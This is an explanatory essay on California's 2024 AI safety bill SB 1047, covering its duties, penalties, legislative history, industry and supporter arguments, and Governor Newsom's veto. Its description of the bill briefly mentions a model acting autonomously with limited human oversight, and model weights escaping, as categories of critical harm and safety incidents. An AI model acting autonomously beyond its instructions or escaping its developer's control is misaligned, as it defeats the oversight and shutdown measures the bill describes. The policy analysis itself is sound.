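# Industry Objections to a Duty of Care for Frontier AI Developers, and the Veto of California's SB 1047

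## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required companies that train these models to take reasonable care that the models did not cause, or substantially help someone else cause, mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, the legislature passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

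The two sides disagreed about whether a developer should owe the public a legal duty of care before anything has gone wrong, and whether a single state should impose it. Wiener called the bill a "light-touch, commonsense measure" that turned promises the large companies had already made into law. Ghaffary (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that many technology leaders, start-ups and venture investors saw the bill as government overreach into a young technology. The two sides were often arguing about different texts, because legislators amended the bill ten times. The version that counts is the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses approved and sent to the governor, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

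### Negligence, and rules that act before harm

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. To win a negligence suit, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk), that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused them a real loss. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonably prudent person or firm would have taken in the circumstances. No statute lists everything a prudent driver or boiler owner does, so a judge or jury looks back at the accident and asks, roughly, how likely it was, how bad it could have been, and how much trouble it would have taken to prevent.

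A negligence claim arises only after harm. If a landlord neglects a boiler for ten years and it never bursts, the tenants have no claim for an explosion. Under a safety rule, the state can require a yearly inspection and fine a landlord who skips it, whether or not the boiler bursts.

Liability and regulation each have a known weakness. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company that knows the hazard best, but it deters less when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. A company that could not pay for a thousand deaths would lose about the same amount if it caused ten thousand. A rule applies before any harm occurs, but the regulator has to know in advance what to require, and every firm pays to comply, including firms that would never have hurt anyone.

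SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, as negligence law does, but like safety regulation it could have been enforced before anyone was harmed. Supporters tended to stress the reasonable-care standard. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a favourable guide to the amended bill, ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) already makes developers liable if they fail to take reasonable care, and the bill only made that obligation clearer. That seems right about the standard, but it leaves out the bill's other provisions. Ordinary negligence law does not require annual audits or incident reports within 72 hours, and it does not normally let a state official sue over a careless act that has not yet injured anybody. Much of the opposition was to those additions.

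### Which models the bill covered

Developers train a model by using very large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numerical parameters inside it. They measure the computation in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Until 2027, SB 1047 would have defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The bill would also have regulated computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

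A model had to pass both tests, so cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold without any action by the legislature. The two figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At half that price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and the duties would apply only above 2 × 10^26 operations. The bill would also have raised the dollar figures with inflation from 2026.

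Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A company that spent less on fine-tuning someone else's model would not have had a developer's duties. The original developer's duties would have extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and certain modified versions, although the definition, read literally, excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

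From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the two computing figures every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar floors. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the Assembly hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

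### What counted as a critical harm

Every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm". The California Legislature defined it as any of four things that a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled":

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or for which it gave precise instructions;
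- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The words "materially enabled" cover misuse by third parties. If a terrorist got real help from a model in making a weapon, the harm would have counted even if the developer never intended it. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the fourth item is open-ended, so a court would have had to interpret both from the surrounding terms.

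Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The bill left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. It left out harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. It also left out harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges applying this last exclusion would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. Together, the exclusions held a developer to account for what its model added, which would be little if the model repeated a published recipe and a lot if it coached an amateur past steps that no public source explains.

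### Duties before training

The first set of duties applied before a developer began to train a covered model, when nobody could yet test it.

The developer would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification with cybersecurity measures suited to the risk, including attacks by well-resourced groups, known as advanced persistent threats. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping training and halting the copies under its control. In deciding how to shut down, it would have had to consider whether withdrawing the model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

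Most of the detail concerned the safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing and safeguards. The plan had to set out protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to describe how the developer would test for that risk, how the tests accounted for others modifying the model later, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

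The developer would also have had to implement the plan as written, name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the plan every year, publish a copy and send that copy to the state's Attorney General. The developer could have blacked out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full text.

Developers would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, but could then have chosen their own tests and safeguards. This flexibility led to the complaint that nobody could know in advance what reasonable care required.

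### Duties before release, and the ban

A second set of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that ran a covered model only inside its own business would therefore have had the same obligations as one that sold access to it.

At that point the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harm and, as far as reasonably possible, to make the model's actions traceable to it, so that investigators could tell what was responsible for an incident.

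The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond testing, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rest of the section required developers to take care, but this ban depended on whether the risk existed. A company that tested honestly and missed a danger might therefore have met the duty of care and still broken the ban. A court could well have interpreted the ban in line with the duty of care, since lawyers usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by what a prudent person could have known.

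### Audits, signed statements and incident reports

From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance, including its internal controls. The developer had to publish the audit report with the same limited redactions. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first year's auditors would have worked from general best practice. (The enrolled text also refers auditors to the wrong subdivision for those rules, the one on computing thresholds.)

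The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first release or use, and every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The statement would have assessed the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's own protocol would not be enough to prevent them. The second assessment would have put the company on record about weaknesses in its plan.

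Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An event counted as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: the model acted autonomously without a user's request, its weights were stolen or escaped, a critical control failed, or someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable such harm.

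The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down what those customers were running. It would have barred developers and their contractors from preventing employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so, even if the employer had broken no law. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which depended on money from a later budget.

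### Enforcement and penalties

The California Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047 through civil lawsuits. Private citizens would have had no general right to sue under the bill, though a whistleblower could have asked a court for an order against retaliation, and victims would have kept any claims they had under existing law. The enrolled text contained no criminal penalties.

The main fine was based on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, valued at average market prices at the time of training. A court could impose up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum was $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. For a $1 billion model, it was $100 million and $300 million. The lower maximums look modest next to a harm of $500 million or more,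 but the Attorney General could also seek monetary damages and, under California's general rules for them, punitive damages. In a real catastrophe, those damages would probably have been far larger than the fine.

The bill allowed the percentage fine in two situations. The first was a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that led to a single death would have been enough. The second was a violation that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", for which the Attorney General could seek the fine even if nobody had been hurt. This applied only from January 1, 2026.

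A paperwork failure that posed no danger, such as publishing a protocol late, fell outside both. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, because the bill did not require harm for an injunction. Cluster operators and auditors faced separate penalties that also did not require harm: up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

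In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed that protocol, how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks, and whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The bill would also have voided contract terms that tried to shift liability under it onto customers.

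### From February to September 2024

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the first amended version on March 20. The Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In the Assembly, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved it 8–0 on June 18 and the Judiciary Committee 9–1 on July 2. The Appropriations Committee approved it on August 15 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047*). Legislators adopted the final amendments on August 19 and 22.

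The August amendments changed the bill more than any others. The differences are clear from comparing the enrolled text with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's detailed summary of the June text. Legislators also amended the bill on July 3, so one or two of the following changes may date from then.

- A duty to take "reasonable care" replaced a requirement that the developer's protocol provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would pose no unreasonable risk.
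- Legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees, and gave what remained of its work to the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency.
- The Board of Frontier Models, which was to supervise that office, grew from five members to nine and kept the power to approve regulations.
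- A floor of $10 million now applied to fine-tuning, where the June text had counted only computing operations.
- A signed statement to the Attorney General replaced the annual certification, and the bill lost its one criminal penalty, for deliberately lying in such a document.
- The percentage fine became conditional on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and its base shrank from the whole non-labour cost of developing the model to the cost of computing power alone.
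- Yearly independent audits from 2026 replaced a certificate of compliance that developers would have needed from a state-accredited auditor from 2028.

Most of these changes favoured developers, though the new audit date was less favourable to them. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic, a frontier developer that had proposed several amendments, became more supportive after Wiener accepted some of them.

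The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Bloomberg reported 41 to 9 that evening, which was probably a running count, since 41 is a bare majority of the 80-member house. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 9, according to the status line in LegiScan's *Comments*, though some other tallies give 30 to 9. Senate opposition had grown from one vote in May to nine, even though the bill had become milder in between.

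The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on September 9. He vetoed it twenty days later, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The legislature did not override the veto, and the news organisation CalMatters lists the bill as failed on its *SB 1047* page.

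## Who opposed and supported the bill, and what each side wanted

Nearly all the large AI developers that took a public position on SB 1047 opposed or criticised it. While the bill awaited its hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no Big Tech company had publicly backed it. A committee analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns". OpenAI came out against the bill in August. According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, it argued that AI regulation belonged with the federal government. Venture investors, chambers of commerce, several prominent computer scientists and a group of California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

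Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had the support of three advocacy groups, many academic researchers, labour unions, Hollywood actors and more than a hundred people who worked at the companies the bill targeted. Anthropic criticised the bill at the start of the summer, but by the end its position was somewhere between those of the supporters and the opponents.

### The case for regulating uses instead of models

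Most opponents said they wanted some regulation of AI, but they thought the law should govern harmful conduct and finished products, not research and general-purpose tools. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and seven other groups asked Newsom for a veto in a joint letter. They wrote that the August amendments could not fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists TechFreedom, the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council among the other signatories.

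The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this argument most fully in a letter to Wiener on August 2, before the August amendments. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that American technology regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers. He credited much of the industry's success to companies' freedom to research, experiment and publish with little interference before that point. Even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages without having been careless, applies only to companies that sell or distribute the defective product. The complaint that SB 1047 would regulate developers who never sold anything still applied to the enrolled bill, whose duties began before training and covered models that a company used only inside its own business.

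Ramaswamy then argued that the bill was unnecessary. Federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out large cyberattacks. Repeating those prohibitions for one technology, he wrote, would achieve little and burden everyone who uses it for good purposes.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) used an analogy to make the point about general-purpose tools in a September 6 veto request, which thirteen other business groups also signed. It compared the bill to making the designers of powerful engines guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around one, and holding them automatically liable if somebody did. The analogy explains well why a maker of components might object to answering for strangers, but it describes the enrolled bill poorly, because the bill required reasonable care and contained neither a guarantee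 nor automatic liability.

Some opponents named rules they would accept. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said he would love to see a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, suggested rules on autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a relative's voice. In most of these examples, someone has already done the harm or is about to do it with a particular product, so legislators can describe and forbid the conduct.

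That approach is harder to apply to the harms in SB 1047. The criminal laws that Ramaswamy cited punish whoever builds the weapon or breaks into the network. They generally do not apply to a developer whose model unintentionally gave that person useful help. A prison sentence is also a weak deterrent to an attacker who expects to die or who lives beyond the reach of American courts.

The two sides also disagreed about whether developers were already liable under civil law. In a letter of July 1 to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, Wiener (2024) wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, and that the bill's liability was narrower because only the Attorney General could enforce it. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software developers usually have contracts with their users, and that courts tend to bar negligence claims for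 purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship. That argument is reasonable for customers, but it largely leaves out people whom an attack injures or kills, who have no contract with the developer.

Andreessen Horowitz treated existing law as sufficient when it called the bill unnecessary, and as limited when it complained that the bill would expand liability. Both can be true if existing law covers attackers and mostly not developers, but then the bill did add something. Wiener had the opposite problem. If developers already faced more liability than the bill would create, the reason for passing it had to be the duties that applied before any harm, and his July letter played those down. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Three weeks later, Anthropic read the bill as allowing large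 penalties without any harm, and the enrolled version still allowed injunctions before harm.

### Developers, investors and open-research advocates

The opponents used similar language, but they stood to lose different things.

The duties would have applied directly to companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta had another reason to object, because it gives away its Llama models for others to modify. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Government Technology quoted the company's complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held responsible for how others used their technology. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one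 of the bill's sponsors, replied that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences.

Investors spoke for smaller firms. Andreessen Horowitz said that it had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and the National Venture Capital Association counted more than 4,200 California AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020 (NVCA, 2024). Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", LAist reported. They also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim that Wiener called false. Few of these start-ups would have trained a model costing over $100 million. Their more plausible worry was that larger companies would release fewer of the models that many start-ups build on, so that start-ups would pay more or have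 less to build with.

That interest is real and differs from Google's, but Transformer pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned shares in OpenAI, so the investors were not speaking only for small companies. Transformer also found that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though it noted that members do not necessarily agree with everything their trade group does.

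The business associations had the widest membership and the least direct exposure to the bill. The Association of National Advertisers and the California Land Title Association, whose members would have bought or used AI systems, signed the California Chamber of Commerce's veto request. The signatories warned that regulating development would drive investment elsewhere and cost the state future tax revenue from AI companies and from industries that hoped to use the technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts.

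Academics and open-source groups cared most about access to models. Goldman named Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent opponents. LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, belonged to both the academic and industry camps. Critics in this group feared that developers would stop sharing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them, and that power would concentrate in a few rich companies. University researchers can seldom afford to train a frontier model, so they depend on others to release one.

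Some of the open-source groups wanted to amend the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, told Wiener on August 8 that they supported the goal of responsible development but that the text needed work to avoid harming the open-source community. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that making developers more accountable fitted positions his company had already taken. He complained that the drafters had pictured only large companies with products to sell, when public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models. An exemption for non-commercial research would have answered much of his complaint but done very little for OpenAI. The AI Alliance also argued for open innovation, but it asked for a veto and was closer to the companies, since IBM and Meta had launched it.

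### The Democrats in Congress

Opposition from Congress was awkward for Wiener because it came from members of his own party and state. On August 7, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to him that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, so developers would have to decide whether a model could cause a critical harm before there were standard tests for this. She also thought the bill had the wrong priorities, because there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation but little evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. She wanted the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, though she liked its whistleblower protections and public computing cluster.

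Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15 with "serious concerns". Four days later, after the Appropriations Committee had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised its new public reporting requirements and acknowledged that it had improved, but still asked the Assembly's speaker not to pass it. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the U.S. House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024).

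As an alternative for the worst cases, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal rules to control the physical tools used to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since a builder needs these as well as instructions. They added that California could not keep a dangerous model from its residents if a developer in another state put it on the internet. Controlling tools makes sense for weapons that need materials and equipment, but it does less about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered, because the model's output may be most of what the attacker needs.

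Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren's first letter on August 11. He replied to the charge that he had ignored present harms by saying that California's legislature handles problems one bill at a time. It had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still alive, including bills on deepfakes, election deception and automated discrimination. He noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some of those bills. This answers the charge of neglect fairly well. Lofgren had also argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for catastrophic capabilities, and Wiener responded by pointing to what the companies themselves had promised.

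### The supporters and the companies' promises

Three groups sponsored the bill, helping to develop it and campaigning for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. According to the sponsors' *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), supporters included more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The best known of the researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks. The sponsors also put forward the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and three former OpenAI employees to speak for the bill.

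Elon Musk also praised the bill, although his company xAI was building large models. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, praised it as well, according to a copy of Wiener's press release in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

These supporters had mixed motives. The unions and Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) fit an older argument about corporate power. Teri Olle, the group's director, said that Big Tech had put profits over the public interest for decades. The Center for AI Safety was more concerned with catastrophe, and Goldman noted that it received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive,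 dismissed the bill's backers on that ground. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. Neither remark is evidence for or against the bill. The employees' support is harder to dismiss, because several of their employers opposed the bill and they knew at first hand how the laboratories tested models, though they were a small minority of the laboratories' staff.

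Supporters mainly argued that the bill would require companies to do what they had already promised. In 2023 the leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Wiener wrote that such promises can change when a company changes its leadership or comes under pressure from competitors, and that SB 1047 would make them law. Hendrycks similarly argued that a later administration could cancel President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

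The opponents used the same promises as a reason to reject the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that many of its members had supported the White House commitments, and that it would back something similar in California the following year. So the two sides largely agreed that large companies should test their models, but disagreed about what should happen to a company that tested them badly or not at all.

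The supporters' argument applies to only part of the bill. If a company has already promised to test for dangerous capabilities and publish a safety plan, a law requiring both should add little burden, and the company's objection to those requirements looks weak. But the companies had not promised to let a court decide afterwards whether their care was reasonable, or to pay 10 percent of a model's computing cost if it was not. A company can revise a voluntary plan as soon as it finds a mistake. It could have revised its plan under the bill too, but it would have had to defend the old one if something had gone wrong in the meantime.

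Supporters also thought it would be too late to act after a disaster. Courts and legislatures usually improve safety by learning from accidents, which works when accidents are frequent and small enough to survive. An engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid might do too much damage for that approach to work. Wiener cited reports that AI models were fast becoming useful for biological weapons work, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt's view that society could not yet defend itself against novel pathogens. Wiener added that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything.

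Lofgren's evidence and Wiener's can both be accurate. Models in 2024 had not caused mass casualties, and most were not capable of it, but tests suggested that they were improving quickly. The choice between legislating on a trend and waiting for a demonstrated danger depends on which mistake is worse. Wiener argued that an unnecessary test would take some of a company's money and time, which he thought minor compared with missing a bioweapon. Lofgren thought that a poorly founded law could do lasting damage to an industry and to open research, and still fail to stop an attacker.

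The bill was also milder than some ideas the industry had proposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended a licensing system to the U.S. Senate in 2023. SB 1047 would not have required anyone to get government permission before training or releasing a model, and Wiener cited this as evidence that the bill was moderate.

### Anthropic's two letters

In June 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that it was too early for this kind of regulation and that the industry should first reach a consensus on how to manage the risks. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood but committed to supporting it if the legislature adopted all of the company's amendments (Anthropic 2024).

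Anthropic wanted the state to deter catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions. Under its proposal, developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a developer that had no protocol, ignored or lied about the one it had, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if the catastrophe was an attack by someone else.

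Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal framework that sets safeguards according to a model's dangerous capabilities, was less than a year old. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Given this experience, the company thought a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse and could lock the whole industry into poor practices.

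Anthropic, however, sided with the bill's supporters on who should answer for misuse, using an analogy much like the chamber's engine. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody should blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. AI developers, by contrast, can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. If Anthropic was right, general-purpose AI models differ from engines in the respect that matters most for liability. The difference shrinks if training cannot reliably make models refuse determined users.

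Like liability in general, the deterrence approach works less well for harms larger than a company's assets, because the company could not pay for them in full. Anthropic kept its exception for imminent risks, which would help in the most obvious cases. But supporters who believed that acting after a catastrophe was too late had reason to want more than the July letter offered.

Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that Wiener thought the August amendments had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. The comparison below shows how far the enrolled bill met Anthropic's main requests.

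| Anthropic's request in July | Did the enrolled bill meet it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another state agency gained power over audit rules |
| Treat the quality of a developer's protocol as evidence of reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the criminal penalty for perjury | Yes |
| Confine enforcement before harm to a few situations | Partly: the large fines needed actual harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
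| Set a fine-tuning floor of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is higher | Partly: $10 million, with no percentage test |
| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | No |
| Remove customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | No |

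On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs". Amodei, who signed the letter, said the company was not certain of this, but he thought a company like his could manage the compliance burden. Compliance would have been easier for a developer that already had a safety framework, and the bill would have required competitors without one to develop one.

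Amodei said that some developers had still not adopted a safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its own tests. The bill would have required developers to have a plan and be honest about it, which he called a major improvement with very little downside. He said it would also make clear that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others, and give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

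Amodei's remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill, and auditors would have had to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care" under rules that a state agency had yet to write. Amodei expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. He did not ask Newsom to sign or veto the bill.

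The letter also gave advice for future bills. Amodei thought the bill's proponents had underrated the drawbacks of burdensome side provisions until very late, which explained part of the opposition. But he did not think disclosure alone would be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. He wanted disclosure backed by a stronger incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or insurance rules.

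## Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his message to the State Senate on September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should act before an AI catastrophe happens but, like the bill's opponents, thought SB 1047 was the wrong law. Most of his reasons concerned how the bill chose which models to regulate. He left out several of the complaints that business groups had pressed hardest.

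### What Newsom had said about the bill

Newsom had been publicly worrying about AI regulation for months. On May 29 the state held a summit with Stanford and Berkeley on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit*, 2024). The news site PYMNTS quoted his warning that California could end up "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated. He did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, later used the warning to argue against SB 1047 in its policy statement *Artificial Intelligence*.

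On September 17, with the bill on his desk, Newsom spoke about it at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he worried the bill might discourage AI development and was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical". The law firm Covington & Burling noted that he expected the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community".

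He also sounded undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that he had stood backstage listening to two AI leaders argue for and against signing, and that with a bill like this the answer depended on "who the last person on the call was". Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, thought his conference remarks pointed toward a veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, reported in his newsletter thezvi that the market's odds of Newsom signing fell from 46 to 20 percent that day.

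In these remarks, Newsom talked mainly about the harm to California's industry. In the veto message twelve days later, he mainly argued that the bill covered the wrong models.

### Choosing models by size or by risk

Newsom wrote that the key question was whether regulation should be based on the cost and computing power used to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He clearly preferred the second approach.

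The bill's supporters could answer that the enrolled text did both, one after the other. Cost and computing power determined which developers had to investigate their models. The developers' findings then determined what they could release, because the ban applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Some road inspectors similarly use a truck's weight to decide whether to stop it, and the state of its brakes to decide whether it can drive on.

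A filter like this is hard to avoid, because nobody knows a model's actual risk until it has been tested. If size did not matter, every developer would have to run the tests, including a student with a small model. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including making it easier for start-ups to enter the market.

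This reply answers the charge that the bill ignored actual risk, but it doesn't address the paperwork the bill required. A developer that tested a covered model and found nothing dangerous would still have had to publish a protocol, hire an auditor every year and send annual statements to the Attorney General. An earlier version included a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it in June 2024, and Mowshowitz blamed the bill's opponents for its removal.

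Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt. The yearly updates to the computing thresholds partly provided for this, since the California Legislature told the Government Operations Agency to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous. But the $100 million floor was fixed, so the agency could not cover a cheaper model, however dangerous. In June the committee's staff had presented the fixed floor as a reassurance to smaller companies, writing that only future legislation could change it. Newsom's criticism is correct here. The legislature had made the bill less adaptable partly to answer the objection that it would burden start-ups.

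### Smaller models and the "false sense of security"

Newsom also argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

The factual part is plausible. Developers can cheaply pass on some of a large model's abilities to a small one by training it on the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz expected dangerous capabilities to start appearing in small models for this reason. A model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text might also help a weapon-maker, even if it cost a small fraction of $100 million to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

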